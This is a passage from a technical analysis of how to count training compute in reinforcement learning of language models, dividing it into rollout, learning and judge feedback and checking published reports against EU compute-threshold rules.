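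The calculation also omits prompts. Suppose each prompt in the example run is 1,000 tokens long. The policy can process it once and reuse the stored results for all 16 attempts, which adds less than 1% to rollout compute. But the judge would normally process the prompt again with every attempt, which adds 11% to feedback compute. Learning compute rises by 12.5% if the training software also reprocesses the prompt for each attempt. *Reuse your FLOPs* includes prompts in its token counts, so its numbers are not directly comparable with those of papers that count only generated text.

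The phrase "tokens trained on" is ambiguous when a model uses tools. A coding agent (a model that works through a task in several steps, using software tools) reads files, error messages and test results that it didn't write. Xiaomi trains the policy to reproduce only the text it generated, but the model still has to process the rest because the policy's next action depends on that text. Learning compute should therefore be calculated from every token that passes through the model, and a developer who counted only the tokens the policy was learning to produce would understate it.

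Other techniques add computation without adding tokens to the finished attempts, so counting those tokens understates rollout compute. Xiaomi pauses unfinished attempts when the policy updates, and the updated policy has to reprocess everything written so far when they resume. Xiaomi also speeds up writing with a small additional model that predicts the next seven tokens, which the policy checks in one pass. The policy's work on wrong predictions produces no text.

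The formulas also leave out work done on CPUs. A program that tests a coding solution may install software and run for several minutes, but the feedback formula counts this as zero because it uses no judge model. In Xiaomi's run, the average time per attempt varied 66-fold across 25 sources of training tasks, partly because of time spent in the policy's software environments. "Near 0" in the table above therefore means near zero model operations, and the tests may still cost a lot of money.

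### Published counts without a judge

AlphaGo Zero is still the clearest case of rollout using more compute than learning. Erben and colleagues give a ratio of 540 to 1. A training step takes as much compute as three forward passes, so this ratio implies that the search behind each move took as much as about 1,600 forward passes. Scoring took almost no compute, since the rules of Go determine the winner.

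A language model normally uses one forward pass for each token it writes. If it is trained on every token it writes, learning takes at least three times as much compute as rollout. Rollout can take more compute than learning only if the system uses search, discards many attempts, or uses a training method with no backward pass.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tests one such method, evolution strategies, on a 3-billion-parameter model. The method makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores the answers each copy writes, and shifts the original's parameters towards those of the better copies. The paper counts 2N operations per token for this method, all for writing answers, and 10N for GRPO. The evolution-strategies run generated 90,000 attempts and the GRPO run 19,200, but GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations because its attempts were longer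 and each token took five times as much compute.

Both runs used a judge, but the paper leaves its calls out of the operation counts, so the published figures omit all the feedback compute and understate total training compute. There were more judge calls than attempts, because some harmful answers needed two calls and the software retried failed ones. The paper doesn't record how much compute these calls used.

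In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They needed no judge model because a program can check each move against the solution. They count 10N per token with a reference model and 8N without, so rollout is by construction 20% or 25% of the reinforcement learning compute. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best split put 5% of the compute into reinforcement learning on a small budget and 32% on the largest. Even at 32%, rollout would take only 6–8% of total training compute. These percentages may not carry over from tiny chess models to large language models, but the trend fits the recent growth of reinforcement learning.

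For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from fixed scoring rules, published estimates give the total compute for reinforcement learning but don't divide it into rollout, learning and feedback. The totals also differ by a factor of about five. Epoch AI put the total at one-fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of pre-training.

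The lower figure is more believable. It implies about 2.7 million chip-hours of pre-training, so it appears to compare chip time rather than operations. Epoch AI's estimate could also be right only if each chip did more than five times as many operations per hour during reinforcement learning as during pre-training. But Epoch AI says large training runs typically reach 30–50% of a chip's peak speed, which rules out a fivefold increase unless the two stages used very different number formats. Erben and colleagues' estimate that post-training was roughly 20% of DeepSeek-R1's compute is probably too high for the same reason, although R1 went through more stages than R1-Zero. DeepSeek is therefore a weaker example of how large post-training had become by early 2025.

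*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* is mainly about using a run's early results to predict how far it will improve. Its own largest run also took 100,000 chip-hours, and its method treats compute as a single quantity. Cheng and colleagues measure only sampling compute, which they define as the number of problems in each batch times the attempts per problem times the number of updates. In these units, the example run is 16 million attempts. They argue that learning compute grows in direct proportion to sampling compute, so it doesn't need to be counted separately. That works within one study that trains on nearly everything it generates. Converting their unit into FLOP also requires the size of the model and the average length of an attempt.

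### Published counts with a judge

Wilhelm and Kao publish formulas for all three categories, and those formulas explain most of the shares they report. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, so they multiply the usual compute for an update by a little over 0.85. Assuming they use the standard 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and 6 for an update, the adjusted update takes about 5.1. When simple programs do the scoring, learning is then 5.1 out of 7.1, or 72% of the compute, regardless of the run's results. With a 3-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, learning's share is 43%.

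These are almost exactly the shares Wilhelm and Kao report for their best runs, so their figures probably reflect how they counted more than any ideal balance their experiments found. The 0.85 is also their own assumption. If they had counted 4 FLOP per frozen parameter, as Erben and colleagues do, the 72% would have been about 67%.

The match suggests that they counted the reward model only once, because counting it under both rollout and reward would have put learning at about 31%. Moving it from rollout to feedback gives a split of roughly 17% rollout, 43% learning and 40% feedback. The budget labels suggest that the runs used only 1.1 × 10^16 to 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP, at least five million times less than the example run.

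Feedback can take nearly all the compute when the policy is small and scoring requires a larger model. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest concepts that might help solve a problem, and a larger frozen model tests the suggestions by trying to use them. For each problem, the small model writes eight sets of concepts, the frozen model writes 128 answers for each set, and a judge grades every answer. Each problem therefore requires 1,024 answers and 1,024 judge calls before the first update.

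The answers belong under feedback, even though they resemble rollouts, because a model other than the policy writes them, and only to score the policy's concepts. By the paper's estimate, writing a set of concepts takes less than 0.3% of the compute needed for the 128 answers that go with it. An update takes three or four times as much compute as writing the concepts, so rollout and learning together make up less than 2% of the total. Feedback makes up the remaining 98% or more, which a developer would miss by counting only the model being trained.

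These sources differ widely in what they reveal about each category.

| Source | Rollout | Learning | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues, on AlphaGo Zero | FLOP per move | FLOP per move | No figure, but negligible |
| Epoch AI, on DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Only a combined total | Only a combined total | No figure, but close to zero |
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | Formula and number of attempts | Formula | Left out |
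| Shen and colleagues | Formula | Formula | None needed |
| Cheng and colleagues | Number of attempts | Assumed proportional to rollout | No term |
| Wilhelm and Kao | Formula, which includes the reward model | Formula and share | Recoverable from the rollout formula |
| *Beyond Repeated Sampling* | Small share of the answers' compute | No figure | Number of answers and judge calls |
| Xiaomi | Share of cost, tokens per step | Share of cost, tokens per step | Share of cost |

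### Xiaomi's three-way split

Xiaomi is unusual in publishing how costs split across all three parts for a large model. It spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 43.8% going to rollout, 43.5% to training and 12.7% to grading. These are shares of cost, so a rule written in FLOP can't use them directly.

The report gives enough detail to estimate the FLOP used for rollout and learning. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. With 42 billion active parameters, rollout takes 2.3 × 10^20 to 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP per step and learning takes 6.8 × 10^20 to 9.3 × 10^20. The learning figure uses 6N FLOP per token because Xiaomi's description of the training objective has no reference model. Over the 30 steps in a published timeline, the two categories would total around 3 × 10^22 FLOP. This is a minimum because it leaves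 out the grader, dropped attempts and the extra attention compute for long texts.

By this count, learning used three times as many operations as rollout but cost about the same, so each operation cost roughly three times as much during generation as during training. Operations commonly cost more during generation because chips that write text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In the first training step of a baseline run in *Think Right* (2025), a paper on training models not to reason for longer than a problem needs, writing the attempts took 250 seconds and the update took 87.5. The higher cost per operation also explains why Cheng and colleagues say that sampling usually dominates the cost of reinforcement learning, even though the formulas give it a quarter of the operations or less.

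Grading is harder to convert because Xiaomi doesn't publish how many tokens its grader processes. For many coding tasks, the grader compares all 16 attempts at a problem together, and it can open files and run its own tests before ranking them, so its token count could be far above or below the length of the attempts. If an operation cost the same in grading as in rollout, the split in FLOP would be about 23% rollout, 70% learning and 7% feedback.

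Even that estimate depends on how much of the policy's output Xiaomi dropped, which the report doesn't include. Xiaomi drops groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, and its token counts seem to cover only the attempts it kept. If it dropped half of the tokens the policy generated, the same compute per token would imply 36% rollout, 54% learning and 10% feedback.

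## Measuring each category on the hardware

A developer can also estimate compute from the chips it used, without counting any tokens. The hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers:

Compute in FLOP = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. If 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, run for 100 hours at 14% utilisation, they perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in total.

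Any of these numbers can change during a run, so the developer divides the run into blocks and adds up the results. Each block is a group of identical chips doing one job for one period, and a large run may need many blocks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that the developer Reflection trained with reinforcement learning for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 Nvidia chips. Reflection several times changed the configuration of the chips that updated the policy. It had between 3.9 and 5.4 times as many chips generating attempts as updating the policy, so a single chip count for each job would be wrong for much of the run.

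### What utilisation measures

The number of chips and the running time are in the developer's records, and the peak speed is in the chip's specifications. Utilisation takes more work to determine, and AI researchers use the word for several different quantities.

The usual measure of utilisation is model FLOPs utilisation, which divides the operations that the model's calculations require by the operations the chips could have performed at peak speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* estimates the required operations as 6 FLOP per active parameter per training token. If a developer uses this utilisation figure in the hardware formula for the same run, the calculation is circular. The figure is the parameter-based estimate divided by the number of chips, time and peak speed, so multiplying by all three again returns the same estimate. The hardware method gives an independent answer only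 if utilisation comes from another source, such as counters on the chips or measurements of a similar run.

Counters on the chips include recomputation, which the European Commission's rule does not count. Reflection used recomputation to save memory during reinforcement learning, which adds roughly one extra forward pass. The chips then perform about 8 FLOP per parameter for every 6 that the rule counts, so a counter would overstate learning compute by a third. Generating attempts involves no such recomputation, so rollout's share would look too small.

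Waiting time causes larger errors. In reinforcement learning, one group of chips (the generator) writes attempts and another (the trainer) updates the policy. The trainer often has to wait for the generator. Chen and colleagues found that it waited 30% of the time in one coding run and 74% in another. If a trainer reaches 35% utilisation while busy but waits 74% of the time, its average utilisation over the whole run is 9%. Multiplying the 35% by the full running time would overstate learning compute almost fourfold.

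The label on a utilisation figure doesn't always show whether the figure includes waiting. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning for agents, reports "trainer active" utilisation but averages it over the whole training step, including time when the trainer is idle. That is the right average to combine with total running time, but it covers only the trainer, not the operations and chips used to generate and score attempts.

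Some utilisation figures don't belong in the formula. Dong, Goel and Yu (2026), in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, define "trainer utilization" as the speed at which the generator produces tokens divided by the speed at which the trainer can process them. At 0.67, the trainer is idle about a third of the time. In one of their runs the ratio was 1.14, which would be impossible for a share of peak speed. The generator was producing more than the trainer could use, and about one attempt in eight would be wasted. They advise developers to deliberately let the trainer wait rather than let attempts pile up, since the policy has usually changed by the time the trainer reaches old ones.

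Pre-training also loses time. Reflection used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days and reached 21% utilisation when the run was going smoothly. At that utilisation, the whole run would have used 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But slow restarts lowered the average to 18%, and only 77% of the running time went into steps that contributed to the final model. Correcting for both reduces the total by about a third, to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

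### Different number formats

Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Chen and colleagues trained their policies in BF16, a 16-bit format, and generated attempts in FP8, an 8-bit format. They call this a common arrangement. Recent Nvidia chips can perform about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16.

The developer has to use the same peak speed in the formula as in the utilisation figure. For example, a generator chip that performs 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s and has a peak of 10^15 in BF16 and 2 × 10^15 in FP8 runs at 4% of its BF16 peak or 2% of its FP8 peak. Either percentage gives the right answer when multiplied by the matching peak. Multiplying the 2% by the BF16 peak would halve the calculated rollout compute but leave learning compute unchanged, so both the total and the split would be wrong.

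A run rarely uses a single number format. Reflection kept some sensitive calculations in a 32-bit format but measured utilisation against the BF16 peak throughout. This works as long as the formula also uses the BF16 peak.

### Measured utilisation

*EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on another language model, counts compute for the EU AI Act and gives utilisation for each stage. Utilisation in post-training was well below 10%, which the report attributes to generating text one token at a time, frequent pauses to synchronise the chips, evaluation steps and small batches.

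| Source | Stage | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Pre-training, running smoothly | 21% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Later training, texts up to 32,000 tokens | 13.7% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Later training, texts up to 512,000 tokens | 7.7% |
| *EngGPT2* | Pre-training | About 21% |
| *EngGPT2* | Training on long texts | About 8% |
| *EngGPT2* | Post-training | Well below 10% |
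| Chen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, trainer only | 10.5% |

Part of the drop for long texts in Beam may come from how computation is counted. The 6-FLOP rule leaves out most of the computation in attention, so the percentages understate how much work the chips were doing.

Chen and colleagues don't give the generator's utilisation, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. In the run with 10.5% trainer utilisation, the generator had three times as many chips as the trainer, and writing an attempt takes a third as much compute as learning from it. If the generator had written only the attempts that the trainer used, each of its chips would have done about a ninth as much work as each trainer chip, or roughly 1% of the BF16 peak. Counting the 60% of attempts that the system discarded could raise the estimate to nearly 3%.

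### Separate and shared chips

A developer can use hardware records to divide compute cleanly between rollout, learning and feedback only when each has its own chips. The developer can then treat each group of chips separately, with its own running time and utilisation.

Many systems instead use the same chips for generation and learning, switching between them at every step. The formula still gives the total compute, but not how it was divided. Suppose the 1,000 chips from the earlier example did both jobs during their 100 hours, with an average utilisation of 14%. The total would be 5 × 10^22 FLOP. If the chips spent 70 hours generating at 5% utilisation and 30 hours learning at 35%, rollout would be 25% of that total. If they spent 80 hours generating at 10% and 20 hours learning at 30%, rollout would be 57%.

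To work out how much compute went to rollout, learning and feedback, the developer needs a log of when the chips switched between them and a utilisation figure for each. Training software can easily record the times. An outsider with only a cloud company's rental records would have neither the log nor the utilisation figures.

Developers may use separate chips for training and generation to gain speed. Thomson Reuters, which developed the models in *Thomson*, compared 64 shared chips with 64 chips for training plus another 32 for generation. Separation shortened each step by 13%, almost entirely because generation was faster. The separate system used 30% more chip time for the same batch (96 chips for 87% of the time), although *Thomson* describes the change as a large gain for little extra cost. Anyone who estimated the separate system's compute from the shared system's utilisation would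 overstate that compute by 30%.

Separate groups of chips can still be hard to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists up to 1,920 trainer chips and 8,576 inference chips, which add up to almost exactly the 10,500 it gives for reinforcement learning. It also describes a judge model that ran as a separate service. The judge's chips must be either included in the 8,576 or missing from the total, and the amounts of rollout and feedback compute depend on which is true.

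Even a physical count of chips can be misleading. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for its main jobs and kept the other 8 as spares, which ran less important work until they were needed. An inspector who counted every chip would overstate the number used for the main jobs by 12.5%. The programs that tested the policy's work ran in more than 20 other computer clusters, which the chip counts don't include.

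### FLOP and chip-hours

Measuring compute in chip-hours instead of FLOP can give a very different split between rollout, learning and feedback. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A regulator might want to use chip-hours because they are close to what a developer pays for and what a cloud company records.

The table converts the example run from the previous section into chip-hours, on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. The assumed utilisation is 5% for writing text and 35% for learning. For the judge, it is 35% for reading, because a chip can process many tokens of an existing text at once, and 5% for writing assessments.

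| Work | FLOP | Share of FLOP | Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours | Share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1.28 × 10^22 | 11% | 5% | 71,000 | 38% |
| Learning | 5.12 × 10^22 | 42% | 35% | 41,000 | 22% |
| Feedback: reading attempts | 5.12 × 10^22 | 42% | 35% | 41,000 | 22% |
| Feedback: writing assessments | 0.64 × 10^22 | 5% | 5% | 36,000 | 19% |

Rollout uses a quarter as many operations as learning but takes 1.75 times as many chip-hours. The judge's written assessments make up a ninth of the tokens it processes but take almost half of its chip time. A developer could therefore save a lot of chip-hours by asking the judge for a score without an explanation, and feedback compute in FLOP would hardly change.

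The assumed utilisation percentages are higher than those in Chen and colleagues' run. At their 10.5%, learning alone would take about 135,000 chip-hours. The table's ratio of rollout to learning chip-hours, 1.75, is more realistic. If the example run had the same relative utilisation as theirs, the ratio would be between 0.9 and 2.25, depending on how long the discarded attempts were.

FLOP is a better unit than chip-hours for a legal trigger. A developer could halve its chip-hours by improving its generation software or moving to faster chips, while training the same model with the same number of operations. However, rental records don't show FLOP directly, so the FLOP estimate depends on the utilisation figure.

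Utilisation can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. At peak speed, Reflection's 10,500 chips could have performed 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP in four weeks of reinforcement learning. At 35% utilisation, they would have performed 2 × 10^25, twice the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 10% for the training chips and 3% for the inference chips, the total is only 2.4 × 10^24, or about 6 × 10^24 with pre-training. Leaving out some smaller training stages, the model would cross the EU's threshold if average utilisation during reinforcement learning were above about 11%. The measured values suggest that it stayed below, but the margin is not large.

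### The judge chips in *Thomson*

Thomson Reuters followed the European Commission's hardware-based method for the models in *Thomson* and gave the judge chips their own rows. All the chips were Nvidia B200s, with a BF16 peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The larger model had these blocks, with two short stages of preference training (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) combined into one row:

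| Block | Chips | Hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
| Preference training | 64 | 16 | 66% | 0.05 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning 1, policy | 208 | 64 | 35% | 0.38 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning 1, judge | 32 | 64 | 35% | 0.06 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning 2, policy | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.40 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning 2, judge | 32 | 137 | 56% | 0.20 × 10^23 |
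| Total | | | | 4.60 × 10^23 |

The judge rows add up to 2.58 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 5.6% of the total and 12.7% of reinforcement learning compute. For the smaller model, judging accounts for about 10% of the total and 21% of reinforcement learning compute.

These percentages reflect how the chips were divided, not how much work the judge did. In each stage, the judge and policy rows have the same running time, peak speed and utilisation, so the judge's share of FLOP equals its share of the chips. In the first stage that is 32 out of 240, or 13%. The judge's share is higher for the smaller model because the same 32 judge chips ran alongside fewer policy chips. The figures would be the same if the judge had scored ten times as many attempts or had sat idle for most of the run.

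Judge chips probably have lower utilisation than the others, because their work arrives in bursts as attempts finish but Thomson Reuters reserved them for each whole stage. It also reduced the judge's workload by checking several claims in one request and using smaller judges for easier tasks. At 10% utilisation, the estimate for the larger model's judging falls from 2.58 × 10^22 to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 3% of reinforcement learning compute.

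Some scoring may have happened outside the cluster, because the training system could send requests to the judge chips or, optionally, to a model hosted elsewhere. These rows wouldn't include an outside company's chips, however much work they did.

### Separating rollout from learning in *Thomson*

The policy rows combine rollout with learning, but the infrastructure section of *Thomson* lists the chips for each. The larger model's usual setup has 128 chips for policy training and 80 for generating attempts, which add up to the 208 chips in the first stage. The smaller model has 64 chips for training and four machines for generation. The table lists those machines as 16 chips, but each has 8, so the figure should be 32. The corrected total of 96 matches the smaller model's first-stage row.

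If every chip ran at 35% utilisation, these counts imply that learning took roughly 53% of the FLOP in the larger model's first stage, rollout 33% and feedback 13%. The rollout figure is probably too high. Thomson Reuters didn't use a reference model, so learning should take about three times as much compute as rollout if the policy trained on everything it generated, but the chip counts give a ratio of only 1.6. The generator chips most likely had lower utilisation than the trainer chips, as in Chen and colleagues' run, although many discarded attempts could also explain part of the gap.

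The second stage has 224 policy chips, 16 more than the usual setup, and it isn't clear which job the extra chips did. That stage accounts for nearly four-fifths of the reinforcement learning compute, and its utilisation is also very uncertain, at 56.3% plus or minus 19.3 percentage points. Across that range, the second stage took between 1.1 × 10^23 and 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The difference between those figures is more than four times the judge compute in both stages combined.

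### Why 85% is doubtful

Thomson Reuters based its estimate of 85% utilisation for continued pre-training on training the smaller model. That is far above the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, and about four times what Reflection achieved, measured against the same peak speed.

The number of tokens suggests a much lower value. *Thomson* gives the budget for this stage as 200 billion tokens, and the larger model has 17 billion active parameters. If the larger model trained on all of those tokens, 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The table's figure of 2.5 × 10^23 is more than 12 times as high. The lower figure implies a utilisation of about 7%. Attention would add some compute for long texts, but it is unlikely to close the gap.

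The 85% may measure how often the chips were busy. Common monitoring tools also use "utilisation" to mean the percentage of time a chip is running any program. A chip can be busy nearly all the time while performing a small fraction of its peak operations, because it spends much of that time moving data. If the other percentages in the table come from the same kind of tool, they are too high as well.

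An error in the pre-training figure would change feedback's share of total compute even if the judge rows were right. If the figure for continued pre-training were 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the total would fall to about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and judging would rise from 5.6% to 11% of it. A trigger based on feedback's share could therefore depend on how accurately a developer had measured pre-training, which involves no judging.

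The chip records do support an upper limit on the judge chips' compute. At their full BF16 peak, the 32 chips could have performed at most 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP across both stages, or about twice that in FP8. If a law set a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for feedback compute, Thomson Reuters could show from the number of chips and the running time that its own judge chips had stayed below it. A developer closer to the threshold would have to justify its utilisation figure, and any developer would have to account separately for scoring done on someone else's chips.

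## Where mixed pipelines make the categories ambiguous

The formulas for rollout, learning and feedback assume that each computation serves one purpose. In a mixed pipeline, one computation, model or chip serves several, and a developer can defend more than one way of counting it. The calculations below reuse the example run, in which a policy with 50 billion active parameters makes 16 million attempts of 8,000 tokens each and a judge with 200 billion active parameters grades them. Rollout took 1.28 × 10^22 FLOP, learning 5.12 × 10^22 and feedback 5.76 × 10^22.

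### Attempts that the software discards or uses late

When the software discards an attempt, the policy has already written some or all of it, and a judge may have scored it. The compute used to write it could count as rollout, because the policy was attempting a training task, or fall outside all three categories, because no update used the result.

Counting only the attempts kept for training can miss a large share of the generation. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a small network to predict whether an AI agent will succeed at a task. To collect examples, the researchers had three language models each play a doctor in 214 simulated cases, 50 times per case, for a total of 32,100 attempts. They then dropped every case that a model always solved or always failed, which removed 41% of the attempts.

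Discarding attempts can also affect what a policy learns. Dong and colleagues compare two rules for discarding attempts that are waiting to be used in training. The first discards any attempt that has become too old. Because long attempts take longer to write, this rule leaves the policy training on a larger share of short ones. The second discards the oldest groups when the queue is full, and has almost no such bias.

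The simplest convention is to count everything the policy writes as rollout, including unfinished attempts, and everything the judge processes as feedback. The developer would separately report how many tokens were used for training. *Reuse your FLOPs* already keeps separate token counts for sampling and updating, so discarded text stays in the total.

Late use raises a different problem. If generation and training run at the same time, the trainer may update the policy several times between an attempt's first token and its use. Dong and colleagues call the number of versions in between "staleness". When the trainer is faster than the generator, they estimate the average as:

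Staleness = C × M / B + ρ

C is the number of attempts the system writes at once, and B is the number in each update. M is the ratio of the longest attempt in a group to the average, which matters because the whole group has to wait for the longest one. The last term, ρ, is the generator's speed divided by the trainer's. One run had C = 120, B = 240, M = 1.42 and ρ = 0.63, so the formula gives 0.71 + 0.63, or 1.34 versions. The measured figure was 1.26, the lowest of the six runs used to check the formula. The highest was 3.59.

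An attempt's lateness doesn't change how many operations it took, but it could change whether they count. Erben and colleagues' proposed inclusion test covers inputs that depend on the model's current state, and a late attempt depends on an earlier state. A lag of three versions hardly matters, but the test doesn't specify how old an attempt must be to count as reusable data, which Erben and colleagues would exclude. *Reuse your FLOPs* goes much further than a three-version lag, since it starts new attempts from the opening parts of correct solutions collected beforehand.

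A developer can avoid the question by assigning each attempt's category when the policy generates it, however late the trainer uses it. Few attempts will still be unused when the run ends. In the run with the longest lag, each update used 120 attempts, so about 430 (3.59 × 120) would have been in progress or in the queue at any time. Over 1,000 updates, that would be less than half a percent of all attempts.

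### Keeping one answer in ten or one in a hundred

In rejection sampling, a developer generates many answers to a prompt and trains only on the best. With the policy and judge from the example run, writing an answer takes 0.8 × 10^15 FLOP, judging it takes 3.6 × 10^15, and training on it without a reference model takes 2.4 × 10^15. The table shows the total compute per answer kept, in units of 10^15 FLOP.

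| Answers kept | Rollout | Learning | Feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 2.4 | 36 | 46.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 2.4 | 360 | 442.4 |

Learning falls from 35% of the total to about 0.5%, although the update itself is identical in all three cases.

The category depends partly on timing. If the developer generates answers with the policy, filters them and trains on them in one continuous process, this is a simple form of reinforcement learning, and generating the answers is rollout. If the developer saves the best answers to a file and trains on them a month later, the file looks like synthetic data. Erben and colleagues propose an exclusion for reusable data, under which only the 2.4 in the learning column would count. If one answer in 100 is kept, this exclusion leaves out 99.5% of the compute.

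The software has to log the number of tokens sampled and judged as it runs, because the finished file doesn't show whether the developer kept one answer in 10 or one in 100.

The natural convention is the European Commission's, which counts the compute used to generate rejected answers as part of the compute for the answers kept. This compute belongs under rollout if the policy or an earlier version of it generated the answers. If an unrelated model generated them, the compute belongs in a separate data category, because the policy never attempted the task.

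If a company uses the same answers in five training runs, it could count all the compute used to generate them toward the first run, split it evenly among the five, or count all of it toward each run. A threshold applies to the compute behind one model, so counting all of it toward each run makes the most sense, even though the five totals would add up to more compute than the company used.

### A policy that checks its own work

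When a second copy of the policy graded the example run's attempts, feedback took 1.44 × 10^22 FLOP. But the policy could write its 1,000-token assessment after its answer in the same text. It would already have stored its intermediate results for the answer, so it wouldn't need to read the answer again, and grading would take 0.16 × 10^22 FLOP, a ninth as much.

The operations that produce the policy's assessment could count as feedback, because they produce a score, or as rollout, because the policy writes the assessment while generating an attempt. If they count as rollout, the run has no feedback compute. If the software also trains the policy on its assessments, each example grows from 8,000 to 9,000 tokens, and learning compute rises from 5.12 × 10^22 to 5.76 × 10^22 FLOP.

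Reasoning models make the boundary between rollout and feedback harder to find. A model's output may include half a solution, a check that finds a mistake, and a second attempt using another method. If a quarter of the tokens are checks, 0.32 × 10^22 FLOP of the example run's rollout could arguably count as feedback. But a developer would have to decide sentence by sentence which tokens were checks.

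A workable convention is to classify a policy's check of its own answer by how the check is used. If it only helps the policy write a better answer, it is rollout. If the software takes a grade from the text and uses it as the score in an update, the tokens that produce the grade are feedback. To separate those tokens, the policy must mark where its assessment starts. Without a marker, the developer should count the whole text as rollout and report that the policy grades itself, since a feedback figure of zero would otherwise look like training scored by simple programs.

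### A teacher that scores the student's tokens

Ordinary distillation trains the student on a fixed set of texts. In a newer form, often called on-policy distillation, the student generates the text, and the teacher calculates the probability that it would have generated each token. The update makes the student more likely to generate tokens to which the teacher gives a high probability and less likely to generate the others.

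The teacher's work resembles feedback, because it grades an attempt. It also resembles learning, because its probabilities go straight into the formula for the update. And many accounting rules treat what a teacher produces as data. Suppose a 200-billion-parameter teacher replaces the judge in the example run. It reads every attempt but writes nothing, and the run has no reference model. In units of 10^22 FLOP, the split could be any of these:

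| Teacher's pass counted as | Rollout | Learning | Feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 1.28 (12.5%) | 3.84 (37.5%) | 5.12 (50%) | 10.24 |
| Learning | 1.28 (12.5%) | 8.96 (87.5%) | 0 | 10.24 |
| Excluded data | 1.28 (25%) | 3.84 (75%) | 0 | 5.12 |

The same training could therefore have a feedback share of half or zero, and the third option also halves the total.

Erben and colleagues would reject the third option, since their list of techniques that count includes distillation from a teacher that supplies probabilities. They still call distillation an open problem, because it gives the student access to the teacher's internal outputs as well as finished text. Epoch AI similarly uses "synthetic data" for text that a teacher writes and "distillation" for training on the teacher's probabilities.

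The teacher model's compute fits best under feedback when the teacher scores the student's own attempts. Those scores apply to one student at one stage, so they are of little use for training another model. If the teacher writes text that the student learns to copy, the teacher's compute fits better under data. The teacher might do the same number of operations in either case.

This convention is awkward to apply to the reference model, which does the same calculation on the policy's attempts but has its pass included in the learning formula. Some training methods subtract the drift penalty from the score, which makes the pass look like feedback, while GRPO normally adds the penalty to the update formula, although the operations are identical. Shen and colleagues count 2 of every 10 FLOP for this pass, so a fifth of their reinforcement learning compute could change category. In the example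 run, moving it would lower learning from 42% to 32% and raise feedback from 47% to 58%. The easiest solution is to report the reference pass on its own line, so that readers can assign it to either category.

### Judges that need training

The compute used to train a judge could count as feedback, since there would be no scores without the judge. It could also count as part of a separate project, like the compute used to build any other model the developer uses. The amount of compute in question depends on whether the developer trains the judge once or keeps training it alongside the policy.

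Suppose the developer first trains the example run's judge on 1 million graded attempts, each 9,000 tokens long including the assessment. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 1.08 × 10^22 FLOP and would raise feedback compute by 19%. Training the judge on every attempt during the run would instead take 17.28 × 10^22 FLOP. Feedback compute would then quadruple to 23.04 × 10^22 FLOP, or 78% of a much larger total.

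Counting only the compute used to train a judge leaves out the work of producing its training examples. The predictor in *Divergent Paths* is a tiny network, with two layers that represent each step as 128 numbers, so "judge training" in this narrow sense would be close to zero. Nearly all the compute went into the language models' attempts and into an outside OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-large, that turned every action and response into numbers. The attempts resemble rollout, but their purpose was to train the predictor.

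The chain can also go back several generations. Thomson Reuters used openly available models as judges for *Thomson*, but its own models eventually outperformed them and may replace them in future versions. If the next Thomson used the current one as its judge, counting the judge's training would add the 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP reported for the current model, about 18 times the reported compute for running the judges. The count for the generation after that could include the compute from both earlier models.

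A reasonable limit is to count the compute used to train a judge only if the developer trained the judge specifically for this policy or alongside it. That compute, including the compute for generating the attempts used as training examples, should have its own line under feedback. An existing model used as a judge would add only the compute for running it. This approach would count more than the Commission's rule, which exempts the training of auxiliary models. It would also require deciding how to count models that a developer built for several policies at once.

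Some older reinforcement-learning methods also train a value model, or critic, to predict the score an attempt will get. The software compares the actual score with this prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with the group's average. A critic as large as the policy needs about 2N operations per token to make predictions and 6N to learn from its errors, where N is the policy's size. In the example run, this would add 5.12 × 10^22 FLOP, as much as all the existing learning compute. The critic's compute fits better under learning because the critic doesn't decide which attempts are good, but a developer could easily describe it as a judge.

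### Tests, tools and outside services

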